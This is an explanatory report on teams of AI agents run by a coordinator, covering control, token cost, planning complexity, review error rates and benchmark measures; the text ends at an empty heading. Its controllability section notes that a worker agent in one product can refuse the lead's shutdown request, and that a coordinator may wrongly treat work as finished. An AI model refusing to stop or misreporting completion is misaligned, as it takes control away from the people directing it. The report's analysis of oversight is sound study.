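# Centrally coordinated teams of AI agents: control, cost and evaluation

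## How a team of AI agents works under one coordinator

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that share the work on one task. In many of these systems, one program, the coordinator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Software developers use such teams to review code and look for faults, and others use them to research questions that would take a single program too long.

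A great deal passes through the coordinator, which might make the team easier to supervise or might make it slow and fragile. Builders have had little evidence to help them choose whether to use one, and according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), practitioners rely on rules of thumb.

From 1975, before language models, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence studied how several programs could solve a problem together. They studied how to divide the work and combine the solutions, and how independent agents could coordinate what they know and do. Classical designs relied on messages in a fixed format, while today's agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language.

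### The parts of a team

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Developers pay for each token the model reads or writes, including the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, so a short answer can be expensive.

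An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search or a program that runs code. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break the loop into steps in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. By "plans" they mean only that the agent produces output which readers would associate with planning if a person had produced it. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and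 it can hold an action until somebody approves it.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the largest size for the company's models as one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words by OpenAI's estimate. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, which is one reason to use a team. A worker with its own window can read dozens of files and return a one-page summary, leaving the coordinator's window free for the rest of the job.

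The coordinator, also called the orchestrator, lead agent, planner or supervisor, is the agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and merges the results. A worker, or subagent, carries out one of those parts. A reviewer, which may be an agent or a person, accepts, rejects or returns work before anyone uses it. The human director sets the goal, is responsible for the result and can intervene. Coordination is central when assignments, results or approvals pass through a single coordinator, reviewer or director. The trace of a run is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

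### One request, followed through the loop

In an invented example, an official asks a team of agents for a two-page briefing on whether free bus travel gets people out of their cars. Her town has no railway, which she mentioned earlier in the conversation but does not repeat in the request.

The coordinator begins by writing a plan that lists what a good answer needs: traffic counts from towns that abolished fares, the cost to the bus operators, and surveys of who the new passengers were. The plan leaves out anything the official knows but did not write down, and it adopts one of several possible readings of her question (she may care only about the rush hour). If the software shows her the plan, she can correct it with less effort now than later, because no work has begun. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (Hannah Kim, 2026) describes a prototype for this stage, in which the person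 and the model work on the plan together. The plan is shown as a graph, with subtasks as nodes and arrows for the data that one subtask needs from another.

Next the coordinator splits the plan into three parts and writes an assignment for each worker. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the coordinator itself passes on only the text of the assignment. The worker doesn't see the conversation with the user unless it is a "fork", which starts with a copy of that conversation. If the coordinator leaves out the railway, the worker on traffic may spend its time on large cities whose residents can take a train. The official could catch this if she can read the assignments before the workers start, though with thirty workers she would have a lot to read.

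The three workers now search at the same time, each in its own loop. The first finds an evaluation of a town where car traffic fell by eight per cent after fares ended; a footnote records that parking charges doubled in the same month. The third finds a survey of the same town, in which most new passengers had previously walked. Each finding helps to interpret the other, but neither worker has both. Products differ in who can intervene while the workers are running. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a person can open a running worker's thread and ask the main agent to steer or stop that worker, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system waited for each batch of workers to finish and could not steer them in the meantime.

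Each worker then sends the coordinator a summary. In Anthropic's kit, only the worker's final message returns to the coordinator, while its searches and the pages it read stay in a separate transcript. Suppose the first worker read twenty evaluations and returns two hundred words, which include the eight per cent figure but omit the footnote. Kim and colleagues call this loss of detail a coordination tax, because a single agent keeps its whole history in one stream while a team has to compress its findings into messages. The coordinator can still ask the worker a further question, and the worker can resume with its full history, but the summary gives the coordinator no reason to ask.

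A reviewer may now check the summaries, and what it can catch depends on what it receives. From the summaries alone, it could notice two figures that contradict each other, but it couldn't tell that a footnote had been left out. If it also had the original evaluation, it could find the parking charges and return the work. The same is true of human reviewers. "Human in the loop" covers several positions, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that each comes with different information, a different delay and a different workload.

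The coordinator merges the accepted parts into one briefing by summarising the workers' summaries. Developers who want the workers' text to reach the reader unchanged have to write an instruction for that. Merging can hide conflicts between the workers' findings. For example, the briefing may report that traffic fell by eight per cent and, a page later, that most new passengers used to walk, without explaining how the two fit together. The official can still intervene as the last reviewer, but she sees only a two-page summary of the several hundred pages the workers read.

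Finally, the coordinator either stops or hands out new assignments. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding agent, warns that the coordinator may treat the work as finished while tasks remain open, in which case the user has to tell it to continue. To keep a team from growing without limit, developers can cap how many levels deep workers may create further workers, how many run at once and how much the run may spend. The software in Anthropic's kit enforces these caps whatever the coordinator does.

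### Who may send messages to whom

A coordinator with workers around it is only one way to connect agents. Kim and colleagues define an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they act in. C is the topology, or who may message whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how to combine the outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the run ends. The researchers vary C and Ω to get five arrangements.

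| Arrangement | Who may message whom | How the result comes about |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | Nobody; one agent works alone | One loop with one history |
| Independent workers | Each worker to an aggregator, and to nobody else | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | The coordinator and each worker | The coordinator assigns, checks and merges, over one or more rounds |
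| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate in rounds and look for a consensus |
| Hybrid | The coordinator and each worker, with some links between workers | The coordinator directs the work, and workers also exchange findings |

An agent that rereads and corrects its own work still counts as a single agent, because all the decisions come from one loop.

The designs are meant to add one feature at a time. Independent workers show the value of parallel effort without any exchange, decentralised teams add conversation between equals, and centralised teams add a hierarchy that includes a check. In the bus example, independent workers would have delivered three separate reports joined together. Decentralised workers might have discovered that the traffic count and the survey concerned the same town, but they would also have had more messages to read. A coordinator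 with ten workers needs ten links, while ten agents who can all write to each other have forty-five, and the number of model calls grows with every round of debate.

### What exactly is central

A diagram of the links between agents is not enough to tell who is in charge. Kim and colleagues separate communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing the work. Beyond this distinction, the plan, the information and the authority to approve can each be central or not. The plan is central if one agent decides who does what. Information is central if findings reach the rest of the team only through one point. Approval is central if one agent or person must consent before an action takes effect or a result counts.

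Real products can centralize planning, information and permission to different degrees. In the agent teams of Claude Code, the lead draws up a list of tasks, but a worker that has finished can take the next free one by itself, so planning is only partly central. Information is not central, since workers can message each other by name. Permission is central, because workers' requests appear in the lead's session, where the person answers them, and no worker can give consent on the person's behalf.

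In the same product, a worker in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead's session, but the software approves the plan on arrival without any review by the lead, according to Anthropic's manual. The permission prompts for edits and commands still apply afterwards. If the user starts the lead with those prompts switched off, they are off for every worker too.

A team could also have a strict central plan without central approval. For example, the coordinator could assign every task but let each worker send e-mails without asking anyone.

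### What it means to control a team

Controllability is how well a director can see what the agents do, redirect them, stop them and trace a result to its cause. A system can provide some of these abilities without the others.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve people who had used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex for over a year. These users could follow what the agent did and abort a run, but they had no good way to redirect it. If an agent took a wrong turn halfway through, they could let it continue and risk the error spreading, or restart and lose the work that was sound. They also could not fully rely on what they saw, because some of it was the agent's own summaries, which they did not fully trust. Twelve interviews cannot establish how common the problem is, and Yan and colleagues were designing a tool to solve it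 by letting users branch off from an earlier step. Still, the lack of a good way to redirect an agent follows fairly directly from how the tools work.

Redirecting a team is harder still, because a supervisor must first work out which earlier decision by the coordinator led to the present state and which workers' tasks a change would invalidate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes two ways a correction can fail. It may be wasted because the system reverts to its old course, or it may do damage because workers carry on with outdated assumptions. For example, if the official tells the coordinator midway that only rush-hour traffic matters and the first worker isn't told, the official's briefing will mix rush-hour figures with all-day ones.

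A team's work can be traced in excellent detail and still be hard to watch as it happens. Some of the builders of multi-agent systems in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) treated step-by-step traces more as a way to explain a result afterwards than as a way to monitor the work. With a full trace, the official could find out a week later where the footnote about parking was lost, but the trace would not have helped her while the team was working.

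In Claude Code's agent teams, the lead can ask a worker to shut down, but the worker can refuse. A worker that agrees finishes its current request or tool call first. The user can also stop a worker directly. Stopping a worker does not undo what it has already done. If an agent asks for consent only after taking an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classifies the exchange as notification rather than control.

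### The case for a coordinator, and the case against

The argument for a coordinator is that it gives the director one place to see the work, check it and stop it. She reads one plan and deals with one agent, however many workers there are. The coordinator can also check for errors before they reach the result, and Kim and colleagues propose that this is why a centralised team might contain mistakes that independent workers pass on. If the argument is right, a fault that researchers plant in one worker's output should reach the final answer less often when the team has a coordinator. People who supervise such teams should also find errors sooner than people who supervise the same number of unconnected agents.

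Critics can object that when everything passes through the coordinator, the team can work only as fast as the coordinator allows. Codex, for instance, waits for all the results the user requested before it returns a combined answer, so one slow worker can delay the whole answer. The coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it misreads the request, it passes the mistake to every worker as an instruction, whereas a worker that misreads its assignment harms only one part of the briefing. In Claude Code's agent teams, the lead keeps its role for the whole session, and no worker can take over. If the critics are right, time and token use should rise faster than quality as a team grows, and a fault in the coordinator should do more harm than the same fault in a worker.

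A coordinator might catch most of its workers' errors and still pass its own errors on to all of them. A fair test therefore has to plant errors in both the coordinator and the workers, and also count the tokens used.

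## What theory predicts about planning and reviewing from the centre

Computer scientists and economists studied planning and reviewing from the centre for decades before anyone built teams of language models. Their results show what a planner gains from having all the information, and how quickly the work of collecting it can grow.

### Planning for several agents at once

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines a team's joint actions as every combination of its members' actions. If each of *n* agents can choose among *a* actions at every step, the team has *a*ⁿ joint actions. With ten actions each, a team of four has 10,000 joint actions per step, and a team of eight has 100 million. As the team grows, a coordinator soon cannot compare them all, which is one reason to split a task into parts that barely affect each other and plan each part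 separately.

Planning is harder still because the agents see different things. Researchers model a single agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies, for every state and action, the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent needs the rule for choosing actions that earns the highest average total reward over a fixed number of steps. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only clues to the state and has to act on those it has collected so far. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) extended the model to teams in which each agent receives its own clues and chooses its own action, but all share one reward.

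In their model, a single planner writes the rules for all the agents in advance, and only the acting is decentralised. The coordinator in the bus example is in a similar position once it has sent out the assignments. Until the workers report back, each acts on findings the others don't have.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best rules is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This means the problem belongs to the class NEXP and is as hard as any problem in it. NEXP contains the problems that an imaginary machine could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly at every choice. For comparison, problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with memory that grows no faster than that, although the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time.

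For one agent that sees the state, finding the best rule is P-complete, and for one agent that sees only clues it is PSPACE-complete. The step up to NEXP matters because mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no algorithm can solve every team problem in polynomial time. If NEXP also contains problems that no exponential-time algorithm can solve, as most of them believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. (Bernstein and colleagues assume fewer steps than states. Longer problems are at least as hard.)

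An earlier version of the paper, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, has a shorter proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. Two agents are each given the position of one square on a huge grid and must name a tile for it, without learning the other's square. They avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to a single tiling that obeys given rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Any two squares may come up, so the agents are safe only if both have committed in advance to the same complete and valid tiling. A grid 1,024 squares wide has over a million squares, but the problem's description needs only a few digits to specify its size. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

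Planning for separated agents is generally harder than planning for a single controller that sees all their clues, even when the separated agents have fewer possible plans. Take two agents with two actions and two possible clues each, over three steps. Before acting, an agent has seen nothing, one clue or two clues, which makes seven possible histories. A rule picks an action for each history, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules per agent and 16,384 pairs of rules. A single controller with both agents' clues would have four joint clues and four joint actions, which makes 21 histories and 4²¹ possible rules, over four trillion. But the controller can work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action for each history separately. The separated agents cannot, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do after clues that the first never sees.

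The controller has a shared belief state, which the separated agents lack. This is one set of probabilities for the states of the world, based on everything that anyone has seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a shared belief state.

Pynadath and Tambe proved that free communication reduces the complexity of the team's planning problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single agent that sees only clues about the state. If the team's combined clues always reveal the state, the problem becomes P-complete. Their proof first shows that every agent should send everything it observes. Sharing never lowers the team's reward, because an agent with complete information can always work out what it would have done with less, and do that. One planner can then treat the team as a single agent whose actions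 are the team's joint actions.

A P-complete problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its table, but the table has entries for each of the *a*ⁿ joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. A coordinator that receives all the information doesn't have to plan around what each agent separately knows, but it still has to choose among the joint actions.

Pynadath and Tambe also make strong assumptions about free communication: messages cost nothing, arrive instantly and without error, and stay in every agent's memory. If messages can have a cost, the general problem is again NEXP-complete. Every token that language-model agents exchange costs money, and a worker that summarises twenty evaluations in two hundred words leaves out much of what it observed.

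In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified easier special cases, with complexity between NEXP and P, using properties such as whether one agent's actions leave the others' situations and observations unchanged. For some problems where the team has to reach a goal, they found algorithms that produce the best plan in polynomial time. Adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class they considered. This suggests that dividing a task into independent parts may help more than adding messages between agents whose work is interdependent.

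### What the worst case leaves open

These theorems concern the hardest problems of each kind, so they don't predict how a team of language models will do on an ordinary task. A briefing on bus fares may be much easier. The theorems also concern the best possible plan, while the official would be content with a good one. Finding a plan that is guaranteed to be close to the best is just as hard in the worst case, but builders of agent teams rarely ask for that guarantee.

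The planner in the theorems also starts with an exact table of probabilities and rewards, which nobody has for a web search or a large program. A coordinator built on a language model writes a plausible plan and revises it when results come in. It may plan well for a problem that is intractable in theory, yet plan badly for a theoretically easy one because it misread the request.

The theorems still suggest that teams will struggle most when the right choice for one worker depends on what another has just found, and least when the parts of the task are independent. The later comparisons of teams with single agents include both kinds of task.

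### Counting calls and messages

Kim and colleagues count calls to the language model, a measure closer to what the system's builder pays. In their formulas, *k* is the largest number of steps an agent may take, *n* the number of workers, *r* the number of rounds in which the coordinator assigns and merges work, and *d* the number of rounds of debate in a team without a coordinator. The table applies the formulas to four workers with ten steps each and three rounds.

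| Arrangement | Model calls | Calls if k = 10, n = 4, r = d = 3 | Messages between agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | k | 10 | 0 |
| Independent workers | nk + 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Decentralised | dnk + 1 | 121 | dn = 12 |
| Centralised | rnk + r | 123 | rn = 12 |

These are orders of magnitude, and *k* is a maximum, so a real run may need fewer calls. The centralised team can use twelve times as many calls as one agent with ten steps. The workers make nearly all of them, since the coordinator adds only three. The count for the hybrid team is less certain because, with one round of exchange between workers, the formula in Kim and colleagues' table gives 124 calls and the one in their text gives 160.

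In their experiments, Kim and colleagues kept teams from using this much more than a single agent by giving both the same maximum total number of steps. The single agent could therefore take more steps, and each worker fewer. If the limit is 40 steps and the coordinator uses three, 37 remain for twelve assignments (four workers in three rounds), or about three each. A worker would use these up by searching, opening a page and searching again. Depending on the budget, a team therefore either uses much more than a single agent or leaves each worker few steps.

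A centrally coordinated team can still be quick because its workers run at the same time. Each round lasts as long as ten worker steps and one coordinator call. Three rounds therefore take as long as 33 consecutive calls, although the team makes 123 in all. One agent would need about 120 consecutive calls to take the same number of steps.

The number of calls is also a poor measure of tokens, because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose each step adds a page. An agent's tenth call then reads ten pages, and its first ten calls read 55 pages in total. An agent that continued for 120 steps would read 7,260 pages, while twelve fresh assignments of ten steps would read only 660 in total. The difference is smaller if the team repeats the instructions to every worker or two workers open the same documents, and discounts for repeated text would further reduce the difference in cost.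 In return for the extra reading, the long-running agent has all 120 pages in view at once by the end.

The number of links matters little in a small team. A coordinator with *n* workers needs *n* links, while *n* agents that can all write to each other need *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With *n* = 4 that is 4 links against 6, and with *n* = 50 it is 50 against 1,225. But the coordinator of fifty workers has 50 links, while each member of the fully connected team has 49, so central coordination reduces reading for the workers but not for the coordinator. The formula gives a decentralised team twelve messages, which understates the work if it counts a message to all colleagues once. Four agents that each read three colleagues' messages in three rounds read 36 in total.

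### The coordinator as a queue

Work that has to pass through one point forms a queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, called M/M/1, items arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and one reviewer can clear μ an hour. An item then spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours in the system, including the review itself.

Suppose a reviewer can clear ten items an hour and each agent sends one item an hour. With five agents, the mean time from submission to the end of review is 1/(10 − 5) hours, or 12 minutes, of which the review takes six. With nine agents, the mean is an hour, including 54 minutes of waiting. With ten agents, the mean doesn't settle at any value, and the queue tends to grow for as long as the team works. The reviewer can clear items as fast as they arrive on average, but because they arrive irregularly, the reviewer is sometimes idle and has no spare capacity to catch up afterwards.

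The model assumes that items arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six minutes. A single reviewer takes one item at a time and never pauses. Each item stays in the queue until it is reviewed and does not come back afterwards. The agents keep producing while their earlier work waits.

Most of these assumptions fail for agent teams, so the mean time may be shorter or longer than predicted. If every review took exactly six minutes, the mean time with nine agents would fall from an hour to 33 minutes. But coordinators often start workers together, so results may arrive together. If five agents submit at the same moment, their reviews finish after 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 minutes, and the mean is 18 minutes instead of 12. Returned work also adds reviews. If the reviewer sends back one item in five, including resubmissions,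 eight agents generate ten reviews an hour. That is the reviewer's full capacity, so the queue no longer has a stable average length.

Agents that stop and wait for approval cannot create an endless queue, but they lose working time. With twenty such agents, the reviewer is almost always busy but clears only ten items an hour, so each agent gets one item reviewed every two hours and spends about half its time waiting.

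Ten agents are too many for one reviewer, but with a second reviewer at the same queue they would wait an average of only 8 minutes for a finished review. When the reviewer is a language model, the software can start another copy. Adding a reviewer is harder when the approval has to come from one particular person, or from a coordinator who is useful because they have seen everything. Two reviewers may also decide similar cases differently, and someone then has to coordinate them. The figure of ten items an hour is invented, and studies of people directing many agents give a better idea of what one person can handle.

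### Adding layers

A builder can also relieve an overloaded coordinator by adding coordinators beneath it. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms lose control from layer to layer, which limits how large they can usefully grow. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is the same at every level, a hierarchy with *n* levels carries out αⁿ⁻¹ of what its head intended. With α at 90 per cent, three levels achieve 81 per cent and five levels 66 per cent.

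Williamson gave two reasons for the loss, both quoted at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). The first is that messages change as people pass them on. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, eighteen people redrew a sketch of an owl, each from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Bartlett also found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings of a story, although the tellers were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. The second reason is that managers have limited capacity, so one who is already fully occupied can take in reports from a new department only by accepting less detail from the others.

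Wider spans reduce the number of levels. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, a hundred workers need three levels if each manager directs ten people, and four if each directs five. A manager with five subordinates has more time for each, so α should be higher. If α is 90 per cent with ten subordinates, the taller hierarchy does better only if its α is above about 93 per cent, since 0.9 squared is 0.81 and 0.93 cubed is roughly the same.

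Other economists disputed that the loss must accumulate. Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring can correct errors between levels. Calvo and Wellisz argued that the loss does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, the first because a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true of a chain of people who each see only the previous copy, but software can forward the original. If every worker receives the official's own words and the earlier conversation along with its assignment, a coordinator's mistake no longer replaces the request, and a worker may notice that the two conflict. The loss in a team of agents therefore depends heavily on what the builder passes down. Williamson's problem of capacity remains, because a worker with all the original material has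 more to read.

Layers also affect speed. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges a hierarchy by its number of managers and the time it takes from receiving information to carrying out a decision. In *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, Schulte and Grüner (2003) apply his model to picking the best of *N* options by comparing them in pairs, where a manager handles one option per unit of time.

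One person would need 240 units of time to go through 240 options. With a top manager and 15 subordinates working in parallel, each subordinate takes 16 options and the top manager then compares the 15 winners, for a total of 31 units. With 30 subordinates, each has only eight options, but the top manager has 30 winners to compare, so the total rises to 38. For *N* options, the delay is shortest with about √*N* subordinates.

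In Radner's fastest design, all 16 managers begin with 15 options each. Half of them then pass their best option to a neighbour and drop out, and this repeats until one manager is left. This avoids having a top manager who is idle at first and overloaded later. With *N* options and *P* managers, the process takes *N*/*P* + log₂*P* units of time, which here is 15 + 4 = 19.

Schulte and Grüner let managers make mistakes, and found that the fastest of the three hierarchies they compared was also the most accurate. If a manager discards the better of two options one time in ten, their formulas imply that Radner's design picks the best of the 240 options 31 per cent of the time, and the design with one top manager 22 per cent. One person working through the whole list would pick it less than 4 per cent of the time, because an option near the start has to survive more than two hundred comparisons.

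These results hold only for work whose parts can be combined in any order. Finding a maximum is such a task, but writing a briefing often isn't. The traffic count and the survey in the bus example have to be read together, so it matters which summaries are combined first. The calculation also assumes that the options stay the same while the managers work. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied organisations that have to keep up with a changing world, and found that processing delays crowd out recent information. A team that edits a program while other people are changing it faces the same problem.

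### What a reviewer lets through

A coordinator that checks work before using it will also misjudge some of it. Suppose workers are right 90 per cent of the time, and the coordinator accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 20 per cent of incorrect work. Out of 1,000 items, it accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 incorrect ones. Checking therefore reduces the error rate from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent (20 errors in 875 accepted items), but the coordinator also rejects 45 correct items.

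If the same reviewer passes 80 per cent of the wrong work, 80 errors remain among 935 accepted items, and the error rate falls only to about 8.6 per cent. Of the 65 items it rejects, 45 were right, so the team would review every item and redo sound work for little benefit. The share of right work that a reviewer passes is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness on its own. Review multiplies the odds of an error by the ratio of the share of wrong work passed to the share of right work passed, so the benefit depends on that ratio.

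A second reviewer can check the projects that the first accepted or reconsider those that the first rejected. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy, and compare them when reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

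With two of the better reviewers from the example, judging independently, the hierarchy accepts about 812 right items and 4 wrong ones, while the polyarchy accepts about 898 right items and 36 wrong ones. Their error rates are 0.5 per cent and 3.9 per cent. The hierarchy is the better choice if a wrong item does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a right item does good. That is surely true for an agent that deletes files, but the polyarchy is probably better for one that collects ideas for a human to sort through.

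A committee is a compromise between the two. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, note that groups may avoid some of the worst errors of individuals but take many hours of work. If three of these reviewers decide by majority, they accept about 893 right items and 10 wrong ones, so just over 1 per cent of the items they accept are wrong, but every item needs three reviews.

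All these figures hold only if errors are independent, which is doubtful when the agents share a language model. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of wrong work in general may catch much less of the wrong work that its own model produces, because whatever misled the worker can also mislead the reviewer. Suppose half of the workers' errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, so that it passes all of those and 20 per cent of the rest. It then lets through 60 errors instead of 20, and the error rate in accepted work rises from 2.3 to 6.6 per cent.

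In this case, a second reviewer may make exactly the same judgements as the first. The error rate then stays at 2.3 per cent instead of falling to 0.5, even though the team has paid for another review. Majority votes among workers have the same weakness, since three copies of a model may all give the same wrong answer. A later section covers experiments that measure how often models make the same errors.

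Using different models would not remove every shared error, because the agents may also share a faulty assignment. If the coordinator leaves out that the official's town has no railway, a reviewer that sees only the assignment will approve a careful report on large cities with good train services. The reviewer could catch the mistake if it had the official's original conversation. Similarly, a reviewer that can run a program doesn't have to rely on reading the code.

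## How teams of agents are measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The simplest rule scores only the outcome of a run, such as whether the answer is right or the program passes its tests. A builder choosing between a team and a single agent needs more information than that.

One reason is that a team may solve more tasks only because it uses several times as much computation, and a single agent with the same allowance might have done as well. A comparison has a matched budget if the team and the single agent may use the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues allowed both sides the same number of steps, but this does not guarantee that they used the same number of tokens.

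A faulty process can also produce a right answer. Suppose the official's briefing correctly concludes that most new bus passengers used to walk, but a footnote about parking charges was lost and the reviewer didn't notice. Scored only on its conclusion, the briefing gets full marks, even though the same failure could lose a fact that changes the answer in the next briefing.

Checking the process is harder than checking the answer, because two runs of the same team can take different valid paths. The coordinator may start with the surveys in one run and the traffic counts in another. An evaluator who compared every trace with a single reference solution would mark down good work. It is safer to check for things that any sound run should contain, such as a source that a worker opened for every figure.

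### One example under seven measures

Suppose a single agent uses 10,000 tokens per task and solves 50 per cent of its tasks, while a team with a coordinator uses 38,500 tokens per task and solves 60 per cent. The agent takes ten minutes per task and the team takes six. The example is invented, but the team's overhead of 285 per cent matches the average that Kim and colleagues give for centralised teams. The table uses their definitions of overhead, efficiency and the error ratio, with tokens as the unit throughout.

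| Measure | How to calculate it | One agent | Team | Who does better |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Success rate | Tasks solved ÷ tasks attempted | 50% | 60% | Team |
| Coordination overhead | (Team's tokens − agent's tokens) ÷ agent's tokens | 0% | 285% | One agent |
| Efficiency | Success rate ÷ (tokens used ÷ agent's tokens) | 0.50 | 0.16 | One agent |
| Cost per solved task | Tokens per attempt ÷ success rate | 20,000 | about 64,200 | One agent |
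| Task-level error ratio | Team's failure rate ÷ agent's failure rate | 1 | 0.8 | Team |
| Elapsed time | Time from request to final answer | 10 min | 6 min | Team |
| pass^3 | Share of tasks solved in all of three runs | 12.5–50% | 21.6–60% | Depends on the tasks |

Efficiency and tokens per solved task always rank two systems in the same order, because both are calculated from the ratio of successes to tokens. Neither measure shows how many tokens each of a team's additional successes takes. For example, if a single agent uses 1 million tokens to solve 50 of 100 tasks and a team uses 3.85 million to solve 60, the team's ten additional solutions take 285,000 tokens each.

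If a million tokens cost $10, each of them costs $2.85. That is cheap if the official loses an hour's work when a briefing fails, but expensive for a company that sorts millions of e-mails and can tolerate some mistakes. Prices also differ between models, so a team whose workers run on cheaper models could use more tokens than a single agent and still cost less.

Comparing the team and the single agent on a matched budget may change the result again. With 30,000 tokens, less than the team uses, the single agent could attempt the task three times. If the attempts succeed or fail independently and somebody can recognise a correct result, the single agent's success rate rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent. This may be realistic for a program with good tests, but additional attempts help much less with a briefing that nobody can check quickly. They don't help at all if the agent fails the same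 half of the tasks every time.

The last measure, pass^k, comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. It is the share of tasks that a system solves in all of *k* repeated runs. An evaluator runs each task *n* times, counts the *c* successes and calculates C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The average of this value over all tasks is pass^k. For *k* = 3, a task solved in six of ten runs has a value of 20/120, or one sixth.

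The success rate alone does not determine pass^k. If the single agent always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass^3 is 50 per cent. If the team has a 60 per cent chance on every task, its pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. Someone who needs the same kind of request to work every time would be much better off with the single agent, even though its success rate is lower.

Published overhead figures need careful reading because the unit can be unclear. Kim and colleagues describe overhead in one passage as a count of messages between agents and in another as a multiple of the single agent's tokens, and they use turns to calculate efficiency. Messages cannot be the unit in the overhead formula, because a single agent sends none and the formula would divide by zero.

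The error ratio is easy to misread too. A ratio of 0.8 may mean 40 failures instead of 50, or 4 instead of 5. If the single agent fails half its tasks, the ratio cannot exceed 2, because the team can at most fail all of them. Kim and colleagues also report a trace-level factor, which uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. This factor ranges from about 4 to 17 in their experiments, while the task-level ratio is roughly 1.1 to 1.3, so a factor of 17 does not mean that the team gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

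### Scoring progress and conversation

Some benchmarks also score what happens before the final result. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) has four kinds of task in which the agents share a goal: writing a research proposal, building structures in the game Minecraft, finding the causes of a database fault, and programming. Each kind has 100 test cases. In two other scenarios, bargaining and the party game Werewolf, the agents' goals conflict. Every agent has a role, and a graph determines which agents may talk to each other.

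In one method, researchers divide each task into milestones. A language model follows the run and records when the team reaches a milestone and which agents contributed. If agent *j* contributed to *n*ⱼ of the *M* milestones, its score is *n*ⱼ/*M*, and the team's score is the average of its *N* agents' scores.

This average depends on how the agents share the work as well as on how much they achieve. A team of four agents that reaches all five milestones scores 5/(4 × 5), or 25 per cent, if each milestone has one contributor, and 100 per cent if all four agents contribute to every milestone. When Zhu and colleagues increased the team from one agent to seven, the score fell, which they attribute to more complex collaboration. But the formula would give a larger team a lower score even if it reached every milestone, with one agent contributing to each.

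A language model also rates the agents' communication and planning on a five-point scale, and the average of the two is the coordination score. This score predicted task performance poorly. In Minecraft, a team built on Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75 out of 100, but the lowest task score, 0.21. GPT-4o mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 on the task. In programming, too, the model with the highest coordination score had the lowest task score.

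Zhu and colleagues also compared four topologies on the research task. A star with one central planner and a network in which all the agents talked to each other scored similarly, but the network used fewer tokens. A tree, in which a top planner directs lower planners, scored worst and used many tokens. This fits Williamson's worry about layers, but the result comes from one kind of task, which another language model graded, and all five models in the study are now old.

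### Scoring what two agents build together

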